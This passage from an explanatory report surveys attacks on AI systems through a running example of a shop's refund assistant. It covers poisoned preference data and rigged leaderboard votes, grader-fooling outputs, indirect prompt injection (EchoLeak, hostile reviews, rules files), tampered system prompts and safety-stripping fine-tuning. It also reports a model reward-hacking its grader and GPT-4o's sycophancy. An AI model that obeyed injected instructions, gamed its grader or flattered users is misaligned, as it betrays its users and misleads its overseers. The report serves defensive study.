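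With DPO, too, a poisoned preference only partly carries over into what a model writes. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models trained with 10% poisoned comparisons learned a backdoor that made them criticise AI unprompted. They wrote such answers less often than their learned preference for them would suggest. A model can rate an answer above its alternative and still seldom produce it, because it could write thousands of other things. Tests in which a model chooses between two answers therefore tend to make poisoning look more effective than it is in conversation.

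### Flipping labels and nothing else

Many annotators only choose between two answers and can't write prompts or edit the answers. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) limited their attacker to changing these choices, but let the attacker see the entire dataset and select which 5% of the labels to flip.

The attacker aimed to make the model's answers longer, which costs customers money because suppliers commonly charge by the token. He took comparisons in which raters had preferred the shorter answer and kept those where a clean reward model gave both answers similar safety scores. He then flipped the preferences in the comparisons with the largest difference in length. After reinforcement learning with PPO, the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86, and 73.10% of answers were longer than those of a clean model. When he instead flipped a random selection of comparisons in which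 the shorter answer had won, 57.09% were longer.

Careful selection also hid the attack better. The share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% with selected flips and to 13.7% with random ones. An attacker whose goal is unrelated to safety can leave the safety scores nearly unchanged, and those may be the scores the developer watches.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the mathematics of choosing flips for a simplified form of DPO. In it, each answer has a fixed list of features, and the model learns only how to weigh them. Let Δ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one, w the change in the weights since training began, and β a setting that controls how strongly the comparisons count. With u = β × (Δ · w), the loss for one comparison is −ln σ(u), and its gradient with respect to the weights is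 −βΔ × σ(−u). If somebody flips the label, the gradient becomes βΔ × σ(u). The difference between the two is:

βΔ × (σ(u) + σ(−u)) = βΔ

The last step works because σ(u) and σ(−u) add to 1. The result doesn't contain w, so a flip has the same effect at every point in training. The attacker can therefore calculate the effect for each comparison in advance. He then needs a set of flips whose effects add up to the push needed to hold the model at his chosen target. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but Yang and colleagues give two methods that succeed under certain conditions.

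A defender can use the same mathematics to work out when an attack must fail. If g is the pull of the honest data away from the attacker's target, and no answer's feature vector has length greater than 1, the attacker needs at least ‖g‖ ÷ (2β) flips. With β = 0.1 and a pull of length 20, they need at least 100 flips, whichever ones they choose.

These guarantees apply to the simplified model. In a neural network, the features change during training, so the effect of a flip changes too. The experiments were also small. In one, the researchers took 50 comparisons from a public dataset and chose a target they knew seven particular flips would reach. Both methods recovered exactly those seven, but the test doesn't show how often a real attacker's goal would be reachable.

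### One customer's thumbs

A customer who rates the shop's AI assistant has less control than any of these attackers. She can write the prompt and give the answer a thumbs up or down, but the model writes the answer, so she can't reward a falsehood that it would never state.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, got around this with prompts that led the model to produce either a true or a false statement, roughly at random. The simulated user gave a thumbs-up whenever the false one appeared. A vote changes the model most when it rewards an answer the model gives only some of the time. If the model already gave the false answer every time, the vote would change little.

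The main experiments trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which the attacker supplied. The training method, KTO, learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings rather than compared pairs. One goal was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. When later asked to choose between a true and a false statement about the animal, the model chose the false one 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

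When they asked open questions instead, the model mostly went back to its old answers about the animal and the news, even when 40% of 5,000 ratings were the attacker's. With 10,000 ratings, half of them hostile, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The exception was insecure programming, where after 200 hostile ratings the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact.

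The paper describes the results with DPO as comparable, but the reported effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. The experiments were simulations on small models. GPT-5, a larger commercial model, also produced the unwanted statement 43% of the time when prompted in this way, but it wasn't trained on the votes.

A single customer would rarely supply a tenth of the ratings, so Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 hostile ratings on the financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model still chose the false statement 73% of the time. They conclude that the number of hostile ratings matters more than their share. Rando and Tramèr had tended to think the share matters more, and Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of comparisons an attacker must add is proportional to the size of the original dataset.

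The Bradley–Terry example suggests how these results could all be right. The fitted gap depends on the ratio of votes on similar prompts, so adding ten thousand ratings of recipes and travel advice does little to offset an attacker's votes for a false claim about the stock market. If the attacker wanted to change how the model answers everything, all of those ratings would help offset his votes.

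### When honest ratings go wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter its users and agree with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published that month, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a second account in May, it added that the update had introduced an additional reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

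This was an accident, and OpenAI reported no attacker. The ratings were presumably sincere, since people tend to like being agreed with. But sincere ratings that share a bias add up just as an attacker's ratings do, and collecting more of them makes the bias more certain. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, including trials with a small group of users, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

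Such a bias helps an attacker hide dishonest votes. If the shop's customers already prefer replies that grant refunds, a hundred dishonest votes for those replies will look like ordinary customer preferences.

### Votes that rank models

Ratings also determine which models look best. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site then uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. Developers advertise high rankings, so they and their supporters have a motive to cheat.

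Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but this is weak protection. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In their offline simulation of the site, about a thousand votes were then enough to change the ranking. Any one model appears in only about 1% of match-ups, so an attacker who votes only when his chosen model appears can rarely vote. But the scores are calculated together, so he can also help that model by voting in match-ups between its rivals, as Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. In their simulation, which used about 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank.

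Such a small number of votes can change the ranking because neighbouring models have almost the same score. Suppose a model has won 5,000 of 10,000 match-ups against equally good opponents, and someone adds 300 false wins. The fitted gap between the model and its opponents rises from 0 to ln(5,300 ÷ 5,000), or 0.058. On the site's published scale, where 400 points stand for odds of ten to one, that is about 10 points. This would hardly change anyone's view of how good the model is, but could move the model past several competitors.

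### When a model does the rating

Developers often replace human raters with language models, which are faster and cheaper. These models can be very accurate when grading ordinary answers. Dutta and colleagues used one to decide which answers in their experiments were harmful, and human checkers agreed with it on 98.5% of a sample of 200 answers.

A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on answers written to fool it. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, presented at a 2025 conference, Zheng, Pang and colleagues built a "model" that returned the same text whatever the question. It achieved an adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model. The text addressed the grader instead of the question, and the researchers wrote it without using the test's questions.

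Much cruder tricks can work too. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined graders that decide whether an answer matches a known solution. Many of them, including commercial models, often accepted a single punctuation mark or a stock opening sentence with no solution after it. The researchers found the problem when a model in training stopped solving its exercises and wrote only such openings, because the grader rewarded them. That case involved no human attacker either. They retrained a grader on empty answers marked as wrong, which largely fixed this weakness, though an adaptive attacker would look for a different one.

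An attacker has to become a rater or bribe one to manipulate a human panel, but only has to submit an answer to manipulate an AI grader. An attacker who has a copy of the grader, or something similar, can practise in private. A trick that works once will probably work on every question, because the same grader marks them all. Human raters get tired and make mistakes, but they are less likely than an AI grader to prefer a lone full stop to a solution.

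### Filters, second opinions and delays

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the poison from their own attack by discarding the 5% of comparisons that the reward model fit worst, as measured by loss. The share of longer answers fell only from 73.10% to 65.31%, while harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter probably removed honest comparisons that were difficult but informative, and it missed many of the flipped labels because the attacker had picked comparisons where the label made little difference to safety.

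Dutta and colleagues tested six existing defences against their backdoor, which is triggered by angry remarks, on a small model with 10% of the comparisons poisoned. Without any defence, the backdoor worked on 75.8% of new angry remarks. Removing words that look out of place reduced this to 70.5%, and the best defence, which blends the model's parameters with those of other models, reduced it to 53.2%. The researchers also asked GPT-5.2 to inspect the training data. It caught more of the poisoned comparisons when they gave it more details about the trigger, but a real defender would not know those details.

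Developers can't simply delete harmful prompts because, as Rando and Tramèr point out, safety training needs them to teach the model to decline such requests.

Some preference training methods are designed to handle wrong labels. Fu and colleagues tested one on an attack that swaps preferred and rejected answers, and it lowered the average attack success only from 30.0 to 28.6. Such methods typically rely on mistakes being scattered at random, and an attacker's are not. IPO, a method designed to avoid overfitting, did better, with an average of 22.7.

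Checking whether raters agree is a weaker test for preference judgements than for labels. Suppose honest raters disagree on a quarter of comparisons, and a dishonest rater flips 50 of her 1,000 judgements. A second rater would then disagree with her about 275 times, compared with 250 for an honest rater. Chance alone typically moves that count by about 14 in either direction, so the difference is too small to accuse her with any confidence.

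Second opinions are more useful as extra votes. A trigger works because honest raters never judge the prompts that contain it. If two honest people also rated each of the attacker's 1,000 prompts, they would outvote him 2,000 to 1,000, and the fitted gap would be −0.7, against him. This would triple the cost of rating, and it assumes that the other raters ignore the trigger and judge the answers on their merits. Rando and Tramèr's annotator both wrote the prompts and rated the answers, so a cheaper step is to have someone else rate the answers to each person's prompts.

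The shop can't easily do this with customers, who write their own prompts and may not want strangers to read them. It could ignore ratings of conversations in which the customer dictated the reply's wording, which would stop the simplest version of the attack by Hillel and colleagues. It could also limit how many ratings each account contributes. With a limit of five a month, 100 hostile ratings would take 20 accounts one month, or one account 20 months. As with spam reports, this makes the attack more expensive for someone who can buy accounts. Chatbot Arena already had rate limits and checks for bots when Huang and colleagues studied it, and its developers worked with them on adding logins and further checks.

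Finally, the shop could hold ratings back for a month or two before training on them. This would give it time to find fake accounts and delete their votes, and an attacker would have to wait longer to learn whether his method works. But waiting doesn't reveal the poison by itself, and running a general knowledge test during the delay wouldn't reveal it either, since the models' scores on such a test hardly changed in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues.

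## How do prompts, and the work of writing them, become a way in?

Attackers who work through labels or ratings have to wait for the next round of training. A prompt takes effect at once because the model reads it before every reply, and much of its text may come from people the developer doesn't know.

### One prompt, several authors

Suppose a customer emails the imaginary shop to say that her new kettle leaks and she wants a refund. Before the assistant can reply, the shop's software assembles a prompt.

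| Piece | What it contains here | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Rules on tone, and a rule that refunds above $100 need a manager | The shop's developers and support managers |
| Tool descriptions | What the refund tool and the parcel-tracking tool do, and when to use them | The shop, and the courier that supplies the tracking tool |
| Memory | A note from March that this customer prefers store credit | The assistant, from an earlier email |
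| Retrieved documents | The returns policy, and the kettle's product page with its reviews | Shop staff, the manufacturer and other customers |
| Email | The complaint about the kettle | The customer |

As the software joins these pieces, it adds role markers, which are tokens or short tags that label each piece as a system instruction, a user's message, a tool's output or the model's own text. Developers intend the markers to establish how much authority each piece has, so that system text outranks a user's message and the model uses tool output as information without following it as instructions.

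It isn't obvious which marker the email should get. If the shop marks it as a user's message, a stranger gets the same standing as someone the assistant works for. If the shop marks it as tool output, the assistant should in principle obey nothing in it, even though the email was sent to ask for something. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues more generally that a message "is not inherently an instruction or data". In its example, an assistant fetches the same email in two situations. In one the email is just information, and in the other it implies a request to share project details, which the system prompt forbids.

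### Roles that models learn from examples

A language model learns to follow the system text from many training examples in which the reply did so. No code inside the model enforces the role markers, so its adherence to them is a tendency, like the rest of its learned behaviour.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strong that tendency is. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five markers: system, user, tool output, the model's reply, and the private reasoning that many models write before replying. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical across markers, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

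Next, they applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening and found that it recognised the model's reasoning by the style of the text. On average, it gave that reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when the correct markers were in place, 83% when they removed every marker, and 85% when they marked the entire conversation as a user's message.

The same thing happened when the researchers marked users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In all four models they examined, the classifier still classified these messages as user text, with average probabilities between 76% and 88%. The probability of tool output never passed 20%. A customer who can't type the shop's role markers can still imitate the writing style of another role.

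To test whether this matters for security, Ye and colleagues had a language model write fake reasoning in the style of the target model and attached it to harmful requests. They targeted six OpenAI models, on which plain requests and standard jailbreaks had succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the fake reasoning, the success rate was between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models and above 80% for the others. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones, 60% of the time compared with 63%. But when the researchers paraphrased the fake reasoning so that it no longer sounded like the model, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

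They also tried an ordinary indirect injection, in which an agent summarises a web page that hides a command to upload a secret file. They introduced the same command in 212 different ways, some of which stated that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack worked 2% of the time in the group where the classifier scored the command as least like user text, and 70% in the group where it scored the command as most like user text.

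The paraphrasing test is better evidence that style causes the failures than the web-page test, which shows only a correlation, but paraphrasing may also weaken an argument in other ways. The internal measurements cover only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, probably smaller than many commercial models. Ye and colleagues conclude that today's models resist injections mainly because they have memorised what known attacks look like, and that they don't reliably identify where text came from.

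### Training models to rank instructions

AI developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an order of priority for conflicting instructions. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which ranks system instructions first, then developer, user and tool instructions. The model's supplier writes the system text and a company that builds on the model writes the developer text, though many people call both the system prompt.

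Guo and colleagues state the rule formally. Start with B, the set of all possible replies, and go through the roles from the top. Each role's instructions define a set C of replies that would satisfy them. After each role:

new B = B ∩ C if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise B stays as it was

The shop's rule forbids replies that grant more than $100 without a manager. The assistant should answer in French if a customer asks, because many replies in French would satisfy both her and the shop. It should ignore her demand for $400 at once, since no reply could satisfy both.

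Taken literally, the rule applies only when instructions conflict. Suppose a review on the product page tells the assistant to recommend a rival's kettle. If no higher instruction rules that out, there is no conflict, and the assistant does what the review says. To prevent this, the shop would have to foresee the request or tell the assistant not to follow any instructions in reviews.

Guo and colleagues wrote training exercises that pair a simple high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, with a short program that checks whether a reply obeys it. A second model without safety restrictions then writes a lower-priority message that conflicts with the instruction, tests it on the model in training, and revises it several times. Reinforcement learning rewards the model in training for obeying the high-priority instruction. Other exercises contain harmless requests that only look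 forbidden, so that the model can't succeed by refusing everything.

After this training, GPT-5-Mini followed the right instruction 94.1% of the time on average across 16 tests, up from 84.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model did slightly worse in ordinary use. On a set of typical work questions, its answers beat an older model's 66% of the time, down from 71%. Its score on one test of conflicts between system and developer text stayed at 86%.

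The gains extended to attacks that Guo and colleagues had kept out of training, which suggests that the model learned more than a list of known attacks. The gains don't show whether it now identifies roles correctly. Ye and colleagues propose using their classifier to check this kind of defence from inside the model. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, reporting that models can internally give too much weight to a lower-priority request.

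Researchers also disagree on how many ranks a model should be trained to follow. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five, because training fixes the set of role markers. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) sets out five ranks, including one for each user's settings, so the model has to keep ten pairs of ranks in order. The shop might want more ranks, with the courier's tool description above a customer's review but below a manager's note.

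### Direct and indirect injection

The hidden line in the CV was an indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the hostile text into the assistant, usually to make it abandon its task or reveal its instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect kind, in which the victim can be another person using the assistant normally.

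Greshake and colleagues describe several ways to deliver such text. An attacker can leave it on a web page or in shared code for a model to retrieve, send it by email, hide it in an image, or persuade people to copy it into a chatbot themselves. The attacker can also plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. The researchers tried the web-page route on Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, which could read whatever page a user had open in the browser. Instructions on the page influenced the chatbot even when the user could not see them.

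At the shop, a hostile product review would reach every customer who asked about that product. Greshake and colleagues point out that an injection can last from one session to the next if the model copies it into its memory. A false note that a customer got the assistant to save in March could therefore still produce refunds in April. They also warn of worms, injections that an assistant able to read and send email passes on to other assistants. They observed that an attacker often only has to state a goal, because the model works out the details.

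### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. In January 2025, the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak internal data by sending the employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack worked if she later asked Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for the answer.

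The attack worked mainly because Copilot put a stranger's email into the same prompt as confidential documents. Microsoft had a guardrail classifier to catch injections, but it missed this one because the instructions read like a normal request to a colleague. The data could then leave the company because the program that displayed Copilot's answers automatically loaded outside content they referred to. This automatic loading is a conventional flaw, and without it the injection would only have produced a strange answer on the employee's own screen.

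Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral present it as the first known case of a prompt injection that could steal data from a product in use. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against customers, so this was a demonstration by researchers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

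The same work describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it had access to a Gmail account. The data left from OpenAI's own servers, so a firm monitoring its employees' computers might have noticed nothing. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and the fix followed in early August.

### Success rates against 2026 models

Prompt injection has become much harder against the best models, at least with the attacks that developers test. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 5, which give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts at indirect injection.

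| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic built the test with the security firm Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. It consists of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Outside involvement makes the comparison more credible, but Anthropic helped design the test and published the ranking, which its own models lead.

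In OpenAI's tests, about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These rates are averages over single attacks, so they aren't directly comparable with the 20.0% above. If each of 15 independent attempts had a 3.77% chance of success, at least one would succeed 44% of the time. That is higher than 20.0%, so either the two tests differ in difficulty or repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reason.

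Anthropic also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios in which the model operated a web browser with Anthropic's own software around it. The Decoder covered the result under the title *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but if attackers could succeed in 1% of such scenarios, a test of 129 would still find no successes about 27% of the time. At 0.2% per attempt, someone who sent the shop 1,000 hostile emails could expect two successes.

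A model that resists known attacks may not resist new ones. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, at most 2% of standard injections hidden in a web page succeeded against most models, but 56% to 70% of those with fake reasoning did. Some developers also publish more test results than others. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

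### Who may edit the system prompt?

A model that correctly ranks instructions follows its system prompt more faithfully, including a bad one. The more successful this training is, the more it matters who can edit the system prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than its predecessor, though better on most other measures.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had three public failures of this kind in 2025. In February, an instruction in its prompt made it ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said that a rogue employee had added the instruction, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. xAI removed it after users pointed it out. The Decoder adds that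 xAI blamed someone who had previously worked at OpenAI.

In May, Grok's answers to unrelated questions began to mention claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's existing review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. By the company's account this too was an insider act, but xAI named nobody and gave no motive.

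The failure in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, was different. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that a software update on 7 July had brought back old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. If that is right, it was an error. To find the cause, the company removed parts of the prompt one at a time and compared the results. It blamed lines that told Grok to be blunt without fear of giving offence, match the tone of the post it was answering, and reply in an engaging way like a human.

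A reviewer could easily have approved the last two instructions. Their effect depended on the posts Grok was reading, because matching the tone of an extremist thread meant writing extremist replies. The error gave outsiders a way to steer the chatbot, and Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

xAI's explanation may be incomplete. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the weekend of 4 July the company had changed the published prompt to tell Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed that directive on the following Tuesday, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Both changes may have contributed. Outsiders could not check, because one of the lines that xAI blamed appears nowhere in the history of its published prompts, as the programmer Simon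 Willison noticed. A task force that wrote to xAI that month, in a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office published (2025), asked which of the checks promised in May the company had actually introduced.

### Text that comes with tools and projects

Many prompts contain text that the operator never wrote and may never have read. A coding assistant, for example, often loads a rules file, a text file stored with a software project that contains instructions for working on it. Programmers copy these files from one another, and anyone who can change the project can also change its rules file.

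The way a file enters the prompt affects how much authority its contents get. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes three levels of authority. The contents of a file that an agent opens while working count as tool output, the lowest level. Instructions that define a custom subagent, a helper to which the main agent hands tasks, rank above the user's messages. If the software automatically loads such instructions from a downloaded project, a stranger's instructions outrank the user's, and the stranger doesn't have to trick the model.

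Chat templates, the short programs that join the messages and insert the role markers, are less visible. Open models usually come with one. Somebody who distributed a model with an altered template could add a sentence to every conversation. The shop's staff would see their system prompt and the customer's email unchanged, and would find the added sentence only if they inspected the text that reached the model.

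Tool descriptions pose a similar risk because the model has to process them to use the tools. The courier's description could include an instruction to send a customer's full order history with every tracking request, and the assistant might treat this as part of the tool's proper use. If the courier's server supplies the description each time, the courier, or anyone who breaks into that server, can change it after the shop has approved it.

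Such files have led to flaws in Amazon's coding tools. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, responded to a researcher's posts about malicious files that could inject instructions into two of its assistants. The assistants could run certain commands without asking a human first, and invisible characters could hide the instructions. In June 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) described a flaw that let commands in a project's configuration files run automatically once a programmer had agreed to trust the project. This second flaw is a conventional one, because it did not require a model to misinterpret its input. Amazon's fix requires the user's approval before a connected tool server can start, according to The Next Web's *A single config file in a cloned repository*.

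The clearest attack on a prompt's supply chain targeted Amazon Q Developer in July 2025. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers install in their code editor, and its source code is public. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that an access token in the project's build system had more permissions than it needed. An attacker used the token to add malicious code, which Amazon's release process then shipped to customers in version 1.84.0.

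Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* reports that the code added to the extension contained a plain-English prompt telling the assistant to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. AWS's bulletin does not mention a prompt. The attacker got the code into the project on 13 July, Amazon released it on 17 July, and the company discovered the problem on 23 July after researchers raised it. A syntax error kept the code from running, so no customer lost anything.

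The attacker got in through an ordinary permissions mistake that standard access control would have prevented. The newer part was the payload, a sentence of English telling an assistant already on the victim's computer to do the destructive work. A scanner that looks for harmful program code might not flag such a sentence.

### Prompt optimisers and false scores

Some developers use a prompt optimiser instead of writing every version of a prompt themselves. The optimiser runs the current system prompt on a batch of requests, has another program score the replies, gives the scores to a language model that writes an improved prompt, and then repeats the process. Anyone who can influence the scores can therefore influence the next prompt, even though the model's parameters never change.

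In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) attacked this process in the laboratory. They used GPT-4.1 both to answer requests and to improve the prompt, starting with a one-line system prompt that asked for a helpful assistant. They ran 50 rounds on harmful requests, then counted how many of a separate set of harmful requests the model answered. At the start it answered about 7%.

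When the optimiser used a score for helpfulness, it responded to the first batch of harmful requests by writing a more cautious prompt, and the rate of harmful answers fell slightly. With a score for correctness instead, the rate rose by 18 percentage points without any further interference. The helpfulness score had apparently also rewarded safety to some extent.

When the attacker controlled the scores and gave high ones to harmful replies, the rate rose by 48 points. The optimiser followed the scores despite its instructions to aim for helpfulness. The researchers then removed the attacker's access to the scoring but let him add text that looked like a score to his own requests. This prompt injection, aimed at the optimiser, raised the rate by 23 points. With fake scores in only 10% of the data, the increase was 10 points.

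These numbers are pessimistic because Zhao and colleagues took the worst of the 50 prompts in each run, which a developer who tested each new prompt would probably reject. All the training requests were also harmful, whereas a shop's customers mostly ask about parcels. Even so, a shop that let an optimiser learn from customer conversations would give its customers some influence over the system prompt.

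### What careful wording can do

The wording of a prompt does help. Zhao and colleagues marked the part of each request that might contain a fake score and warned the optimiser about it, which cut the increase in harmful answers from 23 points to 7. Reddy and Gujral recommend similar tags around text from outside an organisation. But as David C warned, such measures don't rule out attacks. In support of this, Ye and colleagues found that a role marker around a user's message hardly changed how the models represented it.

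A warning may also make an assistant more cautious in general without making it better at spotting attacks. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports this finding. In signal detection theory, response bias is how readily somebody raises an alarm, and discriminability is how well they can tell real cases from false ones. The paper's prompts range from a vague reminder to respect the hierarchy to explicit rules for resolving conflicts.

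Suppose the shop receives 900 honest refund requests and 100 fraudulent ones. The assistant refuses 60 of the fraudulent requests and 45 of the honest ones. The shop adds a stern warning to the prompt, and the assistant now refuses 80 fraudulent requests and 135 honest ones. The usual measure of discriminability is:

d′ = z(share of fraudulent requests refused) − z(share of honest requests refused)

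Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. d′ is about 1.9 both with 60% and 5% and with 80% and 15%. The shop has stopped 20 more frauds and turned away 90 more honest customers. It may want that trade when an injection could empty its bank account, but its detector has become more cautious without getting better at telling frauds from honest customers. The shop could easily miss this if it counted only the frauds.

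Adding rules also lengthens the system prompt, and Ye and colleagues found that models treat text less like system text the further it is from the beginning of the prompt. Inserting extra system markers did not help. A rule at the end of a long system prompt may therefore carry less weight than the developer expects.

Keeping a prompt's wording secret gives little protection. *System Prompts Leaks*, a continually updated public collection, contains system prompts from OpenAI, Google and xAI models. An attacker who has read the refund rules can look for gaps in them, so the shop should write rules that still work when attackers know them.

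### Looking after prompts like code

Version control, which logs every edit, would let the shop restore yesterday's prompt in minutes and find out which manager had pasted in a new paragraph. Review by a second person would catch some bad edits, but someone bypassed xAI's review process in May 2025. To prevent that, the shop's systems would have to refuse any prompt that hasn't passed review, whoever submits it.

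Publishing system prompts gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic and xAI published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish them for their leading models. Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of some tools, which are part of the model's input. xAI's published history lacked a line that the company later blamed for its worst failure. Willison proposes updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

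The July failure also shows that tracking one file isn't enough. By xAI's account, the old instructions came back through a change in the surrounding code. A careful operator would record the complete prompt as the model receives it, including the tool descriptions and template, and raise an alarm if a part that should stay constant changes.

Testing after each edit is important because reading a prompt doesn't show how the model will respond to it. The tests need to include hostile inputs, since an instruction to match the tone of a post looks harmless when all the test posts are polite. The shop would run each new system prompt against a stock of old emails, some honest and some with injections, and count both the wrongful refunds and the wrongful refusals. It would have to repeat the test whenever its supplier changed the model, because the new model may respond differently to the same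 prompt.

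## How can the tuning of a model's policy be attacked?

A shop that can't get the replies it wants by editing a prompt can tune the model. It can train the model on more examples, change what earns a reward, rewrite the rules, or move a filter's threshold. An outsider may try to slip material into this process. A customer of a tuning service can also be the attacker, uploading her own data to remove the model supplier's restrictions.

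### Ten examples for twenty cents

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how much of this safety training remains after a customer trains the model further. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public tuning service, and Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own computers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after tuning, and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

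| Tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful answers before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmful answers before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful requests with answers | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient character | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
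| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20.

The examples in the third row contained nothing harmful. They gave the model a new identity that always obeys and taught it to begin its answers by agreeing. The researchers tested the tuned model with the system prompt they had used in training. That prompt had not been enough to get harmful answers from the original model.

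The last two rows involved no attack. Firms use datasets like Alpaca to make models more helpful, so the imaginary shop could weaken its assistant's safety training just by tuning it on polite replies about parcels. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker could search for the harmless datasets that weaken safety training the most.

Both models are now old, and the percentages may not hold for the models of 2026.

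### Safety training a few tokens deep

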